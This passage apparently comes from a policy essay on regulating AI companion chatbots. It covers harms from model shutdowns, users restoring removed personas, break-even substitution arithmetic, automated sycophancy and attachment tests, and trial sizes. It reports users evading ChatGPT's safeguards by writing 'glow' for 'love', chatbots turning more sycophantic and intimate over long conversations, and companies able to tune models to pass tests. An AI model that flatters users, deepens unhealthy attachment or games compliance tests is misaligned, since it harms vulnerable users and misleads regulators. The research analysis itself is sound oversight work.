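A fall in smoking is good for almost anyone because no level of smoking is safe, but a fall in companion use may help some people and hurt others. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) cite reports that chatbots relieved loneliness about as well as human contact did, and a study in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Other researchers have since published caveats to that study.

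Chatbots can also benefit and harm the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of users, called "satisfied dependents" by earlier researchers, who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. A rule that weakened their attachment might reduce problematic use but make them lonelier, and researchers have no agreed way to weigh one effect against the other.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that features which make a chatbot easier to use in low-stakes tasks may become risky in companionship or therapy. In *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) propose limits on human-like voices, backstories and simulated self-disclosure, but want to leave room for a "meaningful user experience", without saying how much. They also point out that knowing a chatbot is artificial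 can make socially anxious people trust it more and tell it more, so a notice that the chatbot is artificial could have the opposite effect to a health warning.

Changing an existing companion can also distress its users, as the Replika and GPT-4o cases showed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Reddit posts immediately showed more anxiety, stress, suicidal expression and signs of grief, and several of these effects were larger when the change took away more of what sustained the relationship. The average probably overstates the effect of an ordinary update, because the researchers included changes other than shutdowns and complete losses of access only if users had already reacted badly to them.

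### Asking for the old persona back

A chatbot user can sometimes restore what a rule removed by asking for it, whereas smokers who missed the old packs could at most move their cigarettes into a branded tin. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study, one participant wrote "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's safeguards. Others repeated familiar phrases after an update until the companion sounded like itself again. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, members of the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) advised one another to build a custom version of ChatGPT with written instructions.

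Written instructions can change how human-like a chatbot seems. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) gave the same Google model two sets of instructions, one for more human-like behaviour and one for less. People who talked to the first version for 10 to 20 minutes rated it 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.25 for the second. The researchers set those instructions themselves, and companies can give their own instructions priority over a user's. A rule would therefore have to cover what a chatbot does on request as well as by default.

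Users may not need to ask outright. In a preliminary run of 36 exchanges, Singh and colleagues had a simulated user express a little more attachment in each one. By the end, a version of Grok was calling the user "my beloved".

If one company keeps its restrictions, users can take the persona elsewhere. At least six participants in *Large Language Lovers* moved companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer. One found the companion much the same on Grok, though "maybe a little less poetic".

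Some users find the copy unconvincing. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old in China who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She lost him in the July shutdowns, and said the app ByteDance sent its users to was not the same. Such reactions limit substitution, but they also mean some users lose their companion without finding another.

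### When substitution cancels the benefit

A simple calculation shows how much switching a rule could tolerate. The numbers are an illustration, because nobody has measured them. Suppose that all users start with the same risk of harm, and that total harm before the rule equals 1. A share *m* of users move to unregulated apps, where their risk becomes *k* times what it was. The rule cuts the risk of those who stay by *r*. Total harm is then:

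Harm = (1 − m)(1 − r) + mk

If the rule cuts risk by 20% for those who stay (r = 0.2) and moving raises it by 50% (k = 1.5), the totals are as follows.

| Share who move | Harm among those who stay | Harm among those who move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 29% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1.08 |

Suppose a rule makes a companion app 20% less risky for users who stay, but those who leave switch to apps 50% riskier than the original. The overall benefit disappears once about 29% of users switch. If the new apps were twice as risky as the original, 17% would be enough. In general, when the new apps are riskier, the break-even share is r ÷ (r + k − 1), where r is the proportional cut in risk for users who stay and k is the new apps' risk divided by the original app's risk before the rule. If the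 new apps were no riskier, switching would reduce the benefit but never cause a net increase in risk.

The assumption of equal risk favors the rule, because the most attached users have the strongest reason to leave. If users who left had been three times as likely to come to harm as those who stayed, the break-even share would fall from 29% to about 12%. A regulator would therefore learn more from the number of heavily attached users who left than from the total number who left.

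### Testing for compliance

An inspector can check a cigarette pack's colour against a sample and measure its lettering with a ruler. There is no comparable reference for a chatbot's flattery, but researchers have built automated tests that a regulator might adapt. Typically, one language model plays the user, the chatbot under test replies, and one or more other models, called judges, score the replies.

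Short tests miss a lot of behaviour that appears only later in a conversation. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, sent four models 368 single messages designed to draw out 31 companionship behaviours. All four encouraged companionship more often than they set boundaries, but a chatbot that set a boundary in its first reply might still encourage companionship later. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for 14 human-like behaviours over five exchanges, and for nine of them at least half the cases first appeared after the opening reply. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that sycophancy under direct questioning rose from 22% to 71% over a conversation.

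Longer tests now exist. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests eight current models in 500 scenarios where a simulated user pushes for agreement or wants sympathy. It scores flattery and coldness separately. Of the flattery failures, 94% came after the first reply. Singh and colleagues test how chatbots respond to a user who grows more attached. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of emotional support from 28 chatbots.

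| Test | Exchanges | Evidence that it is reliable | Main weakness for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 5 | When judges reported a behaviour, they were right over 85% of the time for most behaviours; 1,101 people confirmed that the scores track how human a chatbot seems | Measures human-like behaviour, not attachment |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 5 | Judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another | Relies on one judge and one simulated user |
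| Singh and colleagues | Up to 12 | Two judges ranked the chatbots almost identically | Judges disagreed about many individual results; no human raters |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 | Repeated scoring gave nearly the same ranking | Judges favoured models from their own makers; no human comparison |

These tests are better at ranking chatbots than at deciding whether one has broken a rule. Singh and colleagues used two AI models as judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The first gave the lowest score to 52% of replies and the second to only 9%. The judges therefore reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons between a chatbot under emotional pressure and the same chatbot in ordinary conversation. A company could pass with one judge and fail with the other. Liu and colleagues state that their test supports comparative research, "not certification".

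A high score also may not mean low risk. GPT-4o, whose removal caused so much grief, ranked 27th of the 28 chatbots for emotional support in both English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues evidently reward different qualities from those that made people attached to it.

False alarms are a serious problem if each breach carries a penalty. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether stored memories make a chatbot sycophantic, compared its judge with human labels on 50 samples. The figures imply that the judge correctly flagged 25 of the 31 sycophantic replies and wrongly flagged 5 of the 19 acceptable ones. Suppose a regulator used this judge on 1,000 conversations, 50 of which broke the rule. It would flag about 40 of those 50, but also about 250 conversations that did not break the rule, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Fifty samples are too few to estimate the error rates precisely,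 but people would still have to check the results before the regulator fined anyone.

Regulators could instead compare failure rates over many conversations. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated their test, sycophancy rates moved by 3 to 5 percentage points. The test is therefore precise enough to distinguish a company that has made a real effort from one that has made none. For example, an instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64% to 7%. But the test could not reliably distinguish a rate of 7% from one of 5%.

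The same instruction raised Gemini's failure rate for coldness from 5.5% to 42%, mainly because Gemini ignored or misdescribed the feelings users had shared. On a test that scored only flattery, the instruction would have looked very successful. With an instruction that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, Gemini failed on sycophancy 25% of the time and was no colder than it had been originally. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Companies could tune a chatbot to an official test in the same way, which is why the researchers advise against training models on their own test.

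Simulated users may also test chatbots too leniently. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users reveal more about themselves, give more positive feedback and are more easily satisfied than real users. A regulator could reduce this problem by checking real conversations too, but companion chats are among the most private records a company holds.

### How large a trial would need to be

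A compliance test can show that a chatbot has stopped flattering people, but only a study of users can show whether fewer of them have a harmful attachment. Such a study would have to be large. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 5% of users have a harmful attachment and that a rule would lower this to 4%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is then:

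n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two groups would need about 13,400 people in total, or roughly 15,000 if one in nine dropped out, as happened in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. That trial's 2,028 participants, split into two equal groups, would have been enough to detect a fall from 5% to about 2.6%, which is probably a larger fall than any single rule could achieve.

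The 5% is a guess, because the true prevalence is unknown. If it were 1%, detecting the same proportional fall, to 0.8%, would take about 35,000 people per group. Researchers could use far fewer people by comparing average scores on a dependence scale, though those scores don't measure harm directly.

University researchers would struggle to recruit so many people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily include enough of them by introducing a change to a random sample first. It would also have to follow the people who left for another app, because otherwise the plainer chatbot would seem to have helped them quit.
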